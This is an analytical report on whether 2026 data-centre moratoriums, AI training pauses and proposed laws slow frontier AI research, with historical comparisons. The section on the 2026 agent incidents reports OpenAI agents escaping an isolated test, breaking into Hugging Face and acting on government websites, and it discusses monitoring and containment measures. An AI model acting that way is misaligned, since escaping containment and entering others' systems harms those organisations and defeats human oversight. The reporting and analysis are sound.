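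Texas matters far more to the industry. In August, Governor Greg Abbott effectively froze new data centre connections to the state's electricity grid, and the grid operator, ERCOT, began auditing its waiting list. On 21 September he told the state's environmental regulator to stop issuing permits as well. BloombergNEF estimates that the grid freeze alone could delay a fifth of all planned American data centre capacity (Walton, 2026, *Texas data center pause puts 20% of US pipeline at risk*).

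Much of that capacity may have existed only on the waiting list. Kern (2026), in *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*, reports that ERCOT's list held requests for 474 gigawatts (GW), over five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met. One gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. The state's chief utility regulator said in June that much of this demand would not come. The regulator resumed normal permit reviews in mid-November, after a pause of about eight weeks. ERCOT was still holding back new connections, and its audit reports were due on 10 December.

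Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium. Their bill would pause data centres above 20 megawatts that have high-performance or liquid-cooled equipment, as well as facilities for developing or running AI models at scale. The pause would last until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. NDTV dates the bill to June, but NYU Stern's *Big Tech’s Data Center Assumptions Are Unraveling*, written before Maine's veto in April, says it was introduced in late March.

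The New York order applies to buildings based on how much power they use, so it treats a site that stores videos like one that trains AI models. The federal bill explicitly mentions AI development and ties the end of the pause to AI safety, so it is much closer to a restriction on frontier research. It is unlikely to pass soon. Brookings found little support for it in Congress, where many members of both parties fear losing ground to China.

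### The vote of 3 November 2026

Counts of the local ballot measures differ slightly. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) uses figures from Ballotpedia and CNBC that cover ten states. *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (FOX 2 Detroit, 2026) cites a consulting firm's count of 44 limits approved and one rejected, and *Election Aftershocks* (Morning Energy, 2026) also reports 44 of 45. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg count of 46 measures that had passed or were on track to pass, including at least 17 outright bans.

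The lists probably differ over which measures were about data centres. Even the one defeat, in the small town of Harwood, North Dakota, is borderline, because voters there rejected an extra review of industrial projects in general. By any of these counts, opponents of data centres won about 98% of the measures. Nearly half of the measures were in Ohio. Morning Energy puts median support at roughly 77% both in counties that voted for Donald Trump and in those that voted for Kamala Harris.

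Such measures usually reach the ballot where opponents have already organised, so the results may overstate hostility elsewhere. In NBC's exit poll, a better guide to national opinion, 76% of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community, and 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. This is compatible with the very low rankings AI received in June, because a voter can call several issues "major" but name only one as the most important. Keith Durkin, a professor at Ohio Northern University, warned against attributing candidates' defeats directly to data centres, because voters' concerns about them were part of a wider concern about the cost of living.

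Candidates who had promised to restrict data centres still won several governorships. Gina Hinojosa defeated Abbott in Texas after promising a moratorium until the state passes new protections. Keisha Lance Bottoms won in Georgia after calling for a pause on all new construction. Amy Acton, who won in Ohio, wants projects to wait until they meet conditions that include paying all their own utility costs. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, calculates that nine states now have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or imposed a pause. Those states have 158.6 GW of planned capacity, including 88.4 GW in Texas.

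This does not mean that 41% of the planned buildings will stop. The Hungarian business article *Lassulhatnak az adatközpont-beruházások a félidős választások után?* (Világgazdaság, 2026) notes that Republicans keep the Texas Senate and both chambers in Ohio, so broad new laws will need their votes. According to Energy News Beat's *Hinojosa Wants a Moratorium on New Data-Center Permits*, Hinojosa does not think she can stop projects that already have approval. A governor can still delay projects without approval, because officials who answer to the governor control many of the permits.

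### The fall in AI shares

Two days after the election, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5%, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value (The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*, 2026). The chip maker AMD lost 17%. UBS analysts estimated that pauses could put at risk around 30% of the data centre capacity expected to open in the United States in 2028, according to The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026).

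Politics was only part of the cause. AI shares had been falling since early October, and higher interest rates had already made it harder for smaller companies to borrow. The losses were uneven, with Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent company, down only 2–2.5% during the day. Mint's *2 things that could hit the brakes on the AI boom* suggests this may be because limits on construction could help the largest cloud companies by forcing all of them to spend less. Their existing data centres would also become more valuable if competitors couldn't build new ones.

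The companies most at risk are the "neoclouds", smaller firms that borrow heavily to buy AI chips and rent them out. The head of one neocloud, Nebius, described some sources of capital as "temporarily closed". Another, CoreWeave, had issued debt in September that was trading at 67 cents on the dollar. Anthropic and Meta both rent compute from CoreWeave, so the neoclouds' troubles could eventually affect frontier research. Large companies could still raise money. Microsoft sold $25 billion of debt after its quarterly results, its first such sale since 2017.

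### State action and spending plans after the election

By early December, politicians in several states had made plans for 2027 but passed few new laws. New Mexico's legislators were discussing a moratorium of about 18 months, and governor-elect Deb Haaland had promised to order a pause on her first day. At least 18 Colorado towns and cities had moratoriums, as KUNC's *Colorado lawmakers will try again to regulate data centers* (2026) reports, while state legislators were preparing bills that ranged from tax breaks to a halt on the largest projects. In New York, a law with stricter regulations was on its way to the governor, according to *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far Enough* (Dalban, 2026).

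The rules are still hard to write after an election. CBS News' *Data center inaction* (2026) describes how negotiations over a 638-page bill in Illinois broke down again after the vote. The bill's sponsor in the Illinois House told reporters that "everything" was left to resolve. Environmental groups, unions and the industry disagreed about water, backup generators and payments to communities.

Texas may act faster, because a majority of its Republican-controlled Senate has signed a bill to regulate data centres' cooling, water reporting, grid use and tax breaks from September 2027. This makes a new pause there more likely to end on schedule, since both parties want rules that would let construction continue.

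Forecasts of spending have changed less than share prices. The Tribune's *Morgan Stanley retains USD 3.4 trillion AI spending forecast* reports that the bank still expects large cloud companies to invest that amount in 2028 and 2029 combined. It delayed 20% of the data centre capacity it had projected for 2028 until 2029, mainly because of Texas and Ohio. The bank had warned in August that "Capital alone no longer clears a site" (Fortune, 2026), so it was already aware of local opposition when it kept its forecast.

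Some work may move abroad. ABI Research expects large training sites to go to remote places with their own power supply, to federal land, and to the Nordic countries, Canada and the Gulf. The firm sells advice to the industry, and its forecast may take years to confirm. A move within the United States looks easier. Training can take place far from a model's users, so a developer can choose a site for its power and permits. States such as Virginia, Arizona and Indiana have no statewide pause and still want some of this investment.

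### From a building site to a trained model

Refusing a permit for a data centre slows AI research only indirectly. The developer loses a building, and a laboratory loses the chips it would have rented there, some of which it would have used for training. The laboratory may find a substitute at each step.

A moratorium would come too late to stop most of the buildings planned for the next two years. Rystad Energy's *Democrats Are About To Run 77% Of America's Data Center Pipeline* (2026) estimates that about half of the capacity planned for 2027–28 is under construction or already has a roof. Only 16% of the capacity that the firm expects developers to complete still needs approval. By September, Oracle had taken delivery of six of the eight buildings at its campus for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas. By contrast, the new safety rules that hit the American nuclear industry in 1979 applied to plants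 that were already half built.

Forecasters give very different figures for what is at risk, partly because their percentages measure different things:

| Source of the estimate | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | About 45% | Planned US capacity in states likely to restrict data centres |
| Thomas | 41% | Planned US capacity in states whose governors back or have imposed a pause |
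| UBS | Around 30% | US capacity additions in 2028 that pauses could put at risk |
| Morgan Stanley | 20% | Projected 2028 capacity that the bank moved to 2029 |
| Rystad Energy | About 3 GW | Capacity that a new Texas pause until September 2027 would delay, out of 121 GW expected in 2027–2030 |

The highest figures include projects that might never have been built anyway. Rystad Energy gives little or no weight to speculative projects, so its 3 GW is the most useful estimate of the actual delay, although it depends on the firm's judgement of which projects are speculative. If the pauses last another year, the firm expects about 170 GW of installed capacity at the end of 2029 instead of 177 GW, a shortfall of 4%. The compute of a laboratory that triples it every year grows by 4% in two weeks. The loss of compute would be somewhat larger than 4%, because the missing buildings would have contained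 the newest chips.

Rystad Energy expects grid contracts to matter longer than the pauses. Virginia will soon require new large customers to commit for 14 years and provide up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt, or up to $1.5 billion for a 1 GW campus. A company like Microsoft can afford this, but a developer without a customer may not be able to.

Most effects would come late because of how long construction takes. *AI data centers*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, reports that the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A refusal in early 2027 would therefore usually affect a building due to open around the end of 2028. The largest site's power capacity has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. If the trend continues, the largest sites of 2029 will be several times larger than today's, and their developers will need permission from much more hostile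 local governments.

### Growth through a larger share of existing compute

Even if construction slows, a leading laboratory can take over compute that others are using. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Together with Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, it probably used less than half. The rest is used for many other purposes, including other companies' models and recommendation systems. Anthropic has already agreed to rent xAI's entire Colossus 1 data centre and part of another, for up to $15 billion a year.

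A simple calculation shows how much time this could buy. If a laboratory's compute and the world's total both grow at steady rates, the laboratory's share after t years is

share = starting share × (laboratory's yearly growth ÷ total yearly growth)^t

Suppose a laboratory holds 15% of AI compute and triples its compute each year, while the total grows 2.5-fold (illustrative figures). Its share then grows by a fifth each year and reaches 50% after about 6.6 years. If restrictions cut the growth of the total to 1.5-fold, its share doubles each year and reaches 50% after about 1.7 years. Until then, the restrictions do not slow the growth of the laboratory's own compute.

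If the laboratory can't get more than half of the total, because rivals and other users need the rest, its compute can grow only 1.5-fold a year once it reaches that limit. After two years it has 7.5 times its original compute instead of 9 times, a delay of about two months. After three years it has about 11 times instead of 27 times, a delay of almost ten months. A restriction can therefore look harmless for well over a year and then slow the laboratory sharply.

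The example is much harsher than any of the forecasts, and a cut of that size would require restrictions well beyond a few American states. But it is too optimistic in another respect, because several laboratories can't each take half of the world's compute. If the five leading developers together held 45% and each tried to triple its compute every year while the world's total grew 1.5-fold annually, they would need every AI chip in the world after about 14 months. They would have to outbid one another long before that. Epoch AI reports that the hourly price of an AI chip had already risen by about 30% in 2026, before the election.

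A laboratory can also move compute from customers to training. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated that this could keep training runs growing fivefold a year for one or two years, even if total compute grew more slowly. The laboratory would lose revenue, and it would run fewer experiments if its largest training run took compute from other research. Epoch AI thinks slower growth in compute would eventually slow AI progress, partly because researchers need experiments to find better algorithms.

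### Will moratoriums slow the frontier before 2028?

The case for a slowdown before 2028 depends mostly on what investors and politicians do while construction continues. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Democrat wins will slow data center construction*, expects the election to slow building and force technology companies to negotiate. A developer that expects to have less compute in 2029 might start rationing it earlier, and nervous lenders could raise the cost of compute for everyone within months. Srinivas Padmanabhuni, the chief technology officer of an AI testing company, told NDTV that more safety research and regulation would "marginally" slow frontier development, but he was referring to regulation of the models, not a shortage of data centres.

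Praveen Agrawal, who runs the bank OakNorth's Indian business, told NDTV that limits on data centres were unlikely to slow frontier AI development in the near term, because capacity under construction should support new models through 2028. He saw a larger risk to later projects and thought higher costs and slower approvals could lengthen the time between models. Brookings had similarly argued in July that moratoriums would not slow the national momentum behind projects already under way.

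The second view has better evidence. Builders' own problems already push nearly a third of the capacity that Rystad Energy expects for 2027–28 past its planned year, far more than the pauses do. Moratoriums would have a large effect before 2028 only if governments stopped buildings that already have permits or cut off power to operating sites. Even Hinojosa doubts that she could stop permitted buildings. The end of the decade is much less certain. If pauses in Texas and other large states lasted several years instead of months, the leading laboratories could use up the spare compute just as the unbuilt data centres had been due to open.

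## The 2026 AI agent incidents, the training pauses and the new laws

Leading AI laboratories halted or postponed several training runs in the second half of 2026, though no data centre rule has yet stopped a run at any of them. Most of the halts came after AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) entered other organisations' computer systems during testing or training. The halts lasted days or weeks, and much other research continued. American legislators have proposed laws that would let officials halt development, but none had passed by early December 2026.

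### Agents in other people's systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from an isolated test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 agents had taken part, according to Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026). In September another OpenAI research model gained limited internet access. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that by late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

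The incidents alarmed specialists and politicians but did little visible harm to the public. Few people outside the software industry use Hugging Face. Unlike the fictional assistant Nova, the OpenAI model that escaped had not been released.

### What stopped and what continued

Most of the halts affected reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. This stage of training follows pretraining, which gives the model its basic abilities.

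| Period in 2026 | What stopped | What could continue |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks, announced 18 August | Reinforcement learning on OpenAI's latest models intended for release | Smaller training runs, other research, customer products |
| Until 28 August | OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run | Smaller training runs and tests |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of OpenAI's most capable models | Work that did not need those models |
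| From late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Research on the model and its successors |
| November to January at the earliest | Pretraining of Anthropic's next model | Smaller research projects, existing products |

The disruption in August went further than the two-week pause. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that right after the breach, the company stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet tools in its research clusters. Engineers then checked each job before it could resume. Many jobs that used Astra, the company's most capable model, were still waiting on 18 August. OpenAI mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no figure for either. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that work on customer products and other areas of research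 continued.

News reports disagree about the date of the September incident. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, a syndicated report, gives 2 September. But the Indian news agency ANI quotes OpenAI as saying it resumed work on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, which fits an incident date of 20 September. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* notes that this was hours after the company disclosed unexpected behaviour by its agents on American government websites.

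Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have both estimated that the length of task AI systems can complete now doubles about every four months. At that rate, a complete 11-day halt would set the company back by about a tenth of a doubling, so at any later date its best system would manage tasks about 6% shorter than it otherwise would have. The actual delay was probably smaller, since researchers could still analyse results, prepare experiments and work with weaker models. It could have been larger only if restarting was slow or the new safeguards hampered later work.

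Those safeguards may well slow progress more than the pause did. OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes extra compute equal to about 20% of the compute it monitors. If a developer monitored all its work this way, the effect would match the 20% compute tax in the earlier example, which set the developer back about seven weeks. OpenAI monitors only part of its work, so the setback is smaller, but it remains after training resumes. OpenAI also expects to need more pauses. A developer that lost 11 days in every three months would progress about 12% more slowly, and a doubling time of four months would become about 4.6 months.

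OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had done worse in safety tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Exame cites. The decision limited deployment, but would not by itself have prevented OpenAI from studying the model or training a better one.

### Anthropic's delay and its waiting period

Anthropic's pauses were also partial. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company reported that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. He said no incident had caused the delay and that the company wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions.

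Six weeks is about a third of a four-month doubling, so a complete stop would have left the tasks Anthropic's best model could manage about a fifth shorter at any later date. But *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (UA.News, 2026) reports that smaller research projects continue and make up for some of the delay. Dozens of engineers have also moved from improving capabilities to safety, security and compliance, and more than 100 other employees are to follow. If they stay there, this could slow capability research for longer than the postponed training run does.

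Outsiders cannot check how long Anthropic's delay is because they never saw the original schedule. *Same Song, New Ticker*, from the sceptical newsletter Tech Trenches, makes this objection and adds that Anthropic released new models in September and November. It still accepts that something was postponed, because Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus of 26 October, where a false statement would carry legal risk. OpenAI's repairs are also hard to verify. In October, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems and said they had not confirmed the fixes.

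Anthropic has also introduced a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it in research on making future models more capable. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants Congress to require every developer to wait 60 to 90 days, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* attributes Anthropic's shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

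How much such a wait delays research depends on how much each new model helps researchers. If a new model made research 20% faster than the previous one did (an invented figure), researchers who had to keep using the old model would lose one sixth of a day's progress each day. A 14-day wait would then set them back just over two days, and a 90-day wait 15 days. If the new model doubled the speed of research, the same waits would set them back 7 and 45 days. The rule therefore has little effect now, but it would slow development considerably if AI began to speed up AI research a great deal. METR recently estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought much of the acceleration came from AI itself, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

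### Who caused the pauses

The developers' own evidence about their models was the most direct cause of the pauses. OpenAI said it paused in August because of the Hugging Face breach and early signs that Astra might reach the highest level of cyber risk in the company's safety rules. The September pause began five days before the public heard of it. Anthropic told investors about its delay a week before the midterm elections, so the Democratic victory can't have caused the delay, although the company may have expected that result.

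Expected regulation probably had some influence, but it is hard to separate from the developers' own concerns. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei was already asking for mandatory testing in June, before the breach, which counts against the suspicion that he began supporting regulation only when politicians threatened it. By late November, however, the Democrats had won both chambers of Congress, and The Business Times thought the election and public concern made a safety law more likely. A company that has already slowed down voluntarily can more easily influence such a law, or argue that Congress doesn't need a stricter one.

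There is little sign that customers forced any of the pauses. Investors don't seem to have objected to Anthropic's delay either, since its shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of Amodei's announcement. The rise is weak evidence of approval because, as Tech Trenches notes, index funds had to buy the shares that day. Still, the shares would have been more likely to fall if investors had thought a six-week delay would seriously damage the business.

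Public anger was therefore at most an indirect cause of the pauses. It made new laws more likely and gave the developers a reason to look responsible. Without it, OpenAI would probably still have paused after discovering it could not contain its agents, though perhaps for a shorter time and with less publicity.

Competition limits how long a developer is willing to stop. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* says that the company's September pause hurt its competitive position and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow comparable standards. According to Fudan University's summary of a June 2026 proposal, a laboratory that stops alone falls behind without achieving its wider safety aims. The proposal therefore called for laboratories in several countries to stop together, with checks that they had done so. AI developers have set their own limits, as biologists did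 before Asilomar, but they stand to lose far more to a competitor that ignores those limits.

A shared limit would also need a shared measure of capability. In an essay on 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree not to pass a shared limit until they can monitor their models better, but he announced no agreement. One measure he suggests is how well a model predicts the next piece of text. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, the average error was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and Pachocki thinks new abilities could appear at 0.68–0.70. Exame points out that each laboratory uses different data and that later stages of training can make a model more capable without changing this number. A limit based on prediction error alone would therefore be easy to get around, which is why Pachocki wants to combine several measures.

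### Which laws can stop training and which can stop release

The main binding laws on frontier AI were not a response to the 2026 incidents. California passed its law in 2025, and Illinois acted before the July breach. New York settled the final text of its RAISE Act in the spring, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, and under its timetable the European Commission gained enforcement powers over general-purpose models from August 2026.

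| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Strongest power over a developer |
|---|---|---|
| California, Illinois and New York laws | Drafted before the July breach | Required safety policies, disclosure or audits |
| EU AI Act | Enforceable for general-purpose models since August | Fines, restriction or withdrawal of a model from the EU market |
| White House accord | Signed 29 September | None; companies promised internal controls and an outside auditor |
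| FRONTIER Act | Bill under revision | Required audits and disclosure |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation in September | Block on the release of unsafe models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Bill in committee | Order to slow or shut down systems already on offer |
| Ban Superintelligence Act | Bill its sponsors plan to revive in January | Halt to advanced development, permanent ban on superintelligence |

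The EU has the strongest powers already in force, but they apply mainly to the release of models. The AI Act generally excludes research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission couldn't simply order a company to end a training run. But it could make the run less profitable by keeping the finished model out of Europe.

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which has no legal force. The next day, the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed to Reuters that it was investigating the industry. Its inquiry could lead to a court case but does not itself stop any training.

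Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers would have to report incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown. A company that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day. But the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach began in a test of an unreleased model, so the shutdown power would probably not have applied to the event that prompted the bill.

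*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would also make AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care. The draft would override state AI laws, and Congress is as divided over that as over the safety rules. The original FRONTIER Act would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. Its Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, now wants to let states keep stricter rules, but her Republican co-author has not agreed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan's new version would also require audits of recursive self-improvement. These audits would give officials information about frontier research but no power to stop it.

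The Ban Superintelligence Act would directly restrict research. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, explains that laboratories would need permission from a new federal department to work on "advanced" AI. The department would decide what counts as advanced and could change the threshold. Developers would have to suspend such work until safety requirements existed, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. The length of the halt would depend on how quickly the new department could hire staff and write rules. A similar wait for the federal review system for dangerous viruses lasted more than three years.

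Amodei's proposal falls between these bills. He wants government to be able to block the training or release of a model that reaches a certain capability without matching improvements in safety, but he calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar, who introduced the Ban Superintelligence Act with Senator Bernie Sanders and others, replied that laws were better than blog posts.

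A law of this kind will be hard to pass before 2029. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to proceed, and at least 259 in the House. They would need many Republican votes to override a presidential veto. Senior Democrats renewed their demands in late November after Axios reported on safety alarms inside the laboratories. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) follows up on that story. More than four months after OpenAI's disclosure in July, no federal law had followed, and that is longer than it takes for the length of task AI can complete to double.

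States may act sooner. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) quotes Amodei's argument that a federal law should set a minimum that states can exceed. A strict law in California could have a large effect because several leading developers are based there. Those developers could move some research to another state, but moving would be slow and expensive if their staff wanted to stay.

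### The argument about China

The Trump administration opposes limits mainly on the grounds that they would benefit China. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, describes AI as a race and argues that the country with the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military advantages. On this view, a rule that slows American laboratories would shrink a small lead without making anyone safer, because Chinese developers would build the same systems slightly later. On the day he signed the White House accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI.

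This argument is strong against a long American moratorium but weak against pauses as short as those of 2026. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to twelve months. If Chinese developers did not slow down, an 11-day halt by every American developer would use up about 3–6% of that lead, a six-week halt about 12–23%, and a year-long halt all of it.

It also assumes that the lead depends mainly on how fast American laboratories work. A competitor that steals a finished model gains much more than it would from a six-week delay, so a developer that uses those weeks to prevent theft may protect the lead. The lead also depends on access to chips. In December 2025, the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues describe records showing that the administration had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia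 and AMD chips by May 2026. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia says it has since stopped H200 shipments. Even so, the approvals are hard to reconcile with the claim that the United States can't risk a delay of a few weeks.

Amodei shares the administration's concern about China but draws a different conclusion. He supports tighter limits on chip exports, which would lengthen America's lead and so give its developers more time for safety work. In early December, Congress was negotiating over whether to put such limits in the annual defence bill, and the leaders of both parties in the House supported doing so. Those limits could pass sooner than any restriction on American training, and they would slow frontier research in China first.

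## What separates the backlashes that slowed research from those that did not

The AI developers that paused training in 2026 and the biologists who halted experiments in 1974 acted without a large public movement behind them. Some much larger movements had no clear effect on any laboratory. The same five questions for every case give these answers:

| Case | Size of the backlash | Policy lag | What the rule touched | Deployment and frontier research | Duration and relocation |
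|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Scientists' own concern, later one city's opposition | No focusing event | Two kinds of experiment | Nothing on sale yet; research slowed by months | Seven months; little relocation |
| Human embryonic stem cells, 2001 | Organised moral opposition | About three years from the discovery | Federal grants | Nothing on sale yet; US follow-on research 35–40% below the expected level | About six years; donors and foreign partners replaced some funding |
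| Dangerous viruses, 2012–2026 | Dispute among scientists, later between parties | Months in 2014, over six years after the pandemic began | Certain experiments and their federal grants | No product involved; dozens of projects stopped, total effect unknown | Strictest rule dates from 2026; relocation unknown |
| Drug approval, 1962 | National alarm, unanimous Congress | Under a year | Sales and human trials | Launches down by roughly half; weak evidence of less discovery | Delays shorter by 1979; some launches moved to Britain |
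| Nuclear power, 1979 and 1986 | Mass protests, referendums | Months for the first new US rules | Construction and licences | Far less construction, partly for other reasons; breeder research delayed by years | Decades; leading work moved to Russia and China |
| GM crops in Europe, from 1996 | Wide disapproval, supermarket withdrawals | Under three years to an informal halt | Approval for sale | Almost no cultivation; field trials down 76% in three years | Cultivation still low; some companies moved to the US |
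| Machine-breaking, 1811–1832 | Thousands of riots | About a year, to a law that protected machines | No limit on machines | Slower adoption near the Swing riots; very little evidence of less invention | About 20 years locally; inventors may have moved |
| Automation and AI at work, 2023–2026 | Strikes, wide fear of job loss | Days to months of strikes before a deal | Employers' use of machines and AI | Limits in a few industries; no known effect on research | Length of the contracts; no known relocation |
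| US data centres, 2026 | Limits in over 500 localities | Months | Permits and grid connections | Some later construction delayed; little effect on research likely before 2028 | Mostly up to a year so far; sites may move to other states |
| AI training pauses, 2026 | Indirect influence at most | Days to weeks, with no federal law | Certain training runs and releases | One release shelved; research delayed by days or weeks | Weeks; no known relocation |

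The size of a backlash is a poor guide to its effect on research. Thousands of rioters had hardly any measurable effect on invention, while 39 virologists could stop a line of work by themselves. The speed of the policy response is no better a guide. Congress acted on drugs within a year and Europe took almost three years to halt GM approvals, yet the loss of research is clearer in Europe.

Deployment usually fell further than research and stayed low for longer. Rules that restricted research directly tended to cover few experiments or lose their effect after some years. The longest declines in research were probably in nuclear power and European crop science, where the rules applied to building and selling.

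### Four explanations

A backlash might slow research because the rule names research, because a few funders, firms or sites control the work, because the work can't easily move, or because it depends on income from deployment. The ratings here are judgements:

| Case | Rule named research | Few in control | Work could move easily | Research needed income from deployment | Frontier research slowed |
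|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Yes | Little wish to move | No | Briefly |
| Stem cells | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Dangerous viruses | Yes | Yes | No | No | In some projects |
| AI training pauses | Yes | Yes | Little wish to move | Partly | Briefly |
| Nuclear power | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| GM crops | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | In Europe |
| Drug approval | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Unclear |
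| Machine-breaking | No | No | Yes | Partly | Barely, if at all |
| Automation and AI at work | No | Yes, in AI | Yes | Partly | No |
| US data centres | No | Yes | Yes, within the US | Partly | Not yet |

All four restrictions that explicitly covered research slowed it at least a little. But research also slowed in nuclear power and GM crops, where scientists could still work in the laboratory. Restricting research therefore seems sufficient to slow it somewhat, but not necessary. It also slows research sooner than the loss of a market does.

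In nearly every case where research slowed, a few actors had control, but this was also true in two AI cases where research has not slowed. Such control matters only if the people who object have some power over those few actors. Screenwriters could bargain with studios but not with AI developers, and a county council can refuse a site, but the developer can then apply to the next county.

The explanation that fits the cases best is that research slowed where scientists could not easily continue elsewhere or did not want to, and hardly slowed where they could. But knowing that work stopped can bias us toward judging it hard to move. In 2001, stem cell research might have looked easy to move because Britain and Israel allowed it, but few laboratories abroad had the skills. Monsanto's insect-resistant potato fits this explanation badly, because buyers stopped it without any ban.

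Lost income explains much of the damage to research in nuclear power and GM crops, but it fits drug approval poorly. Spending on drug research kept rising even after the 1962 law reduced the number of new drugs launched. The most likely reason is that companies could still sell approved drugs, which was not true of many GM products in Europe.

Deployment may also affect research in a second way. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that many products become cheaper by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. If each doubling cut the cost by 20% (an invented figure), three would cut it by about half. A rule that prevented the later doublings would keep the product expensive and unpopular, which would slow its development further. AI Impacts thinks this happened to nuclear power from about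 1970, though costs also rose in France, which kept building reactors.

The explanations all depend on how easily researchers can replace what they lose. Stem cell scientists eventually found other funding, but European crop scientists could not find other European buyers. An AI laboratory that loses a planned data centre can, for a while, divert compute from its own customers to research.

### What a collection of famous cases leaves out

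Many of the best-known cases come from people asking whether anyone can stop a technology at all. The automation company Mechanize has argued that the future of AI "is already written", while Drago's *Technocalvinism* rejects such total determinism. A few examples of lasting restraint are enough to refute the strongest version of Mechanize's claim, but we can't infer from them how often restraint succeeds.

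AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because it might harm others. It therefore leaves out cases in which people were just as worried but went ahead. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three cases of restraint that the group has investigated: nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It describes eleven others only as "plausible".

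Geoengineering, the deliberate altering of the climate, is the most relevant of the three because the opposition stopped research. AI Impacts estimates that it could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, yet climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented experiments, mainly through a taboo. When the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold within two years, which fits the pattern of a small field where a few people have a lot of influence. But no company could have collected those trillions, so the incentive to pursue geoengineering was much smaller than the total benefit. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt its own cases.

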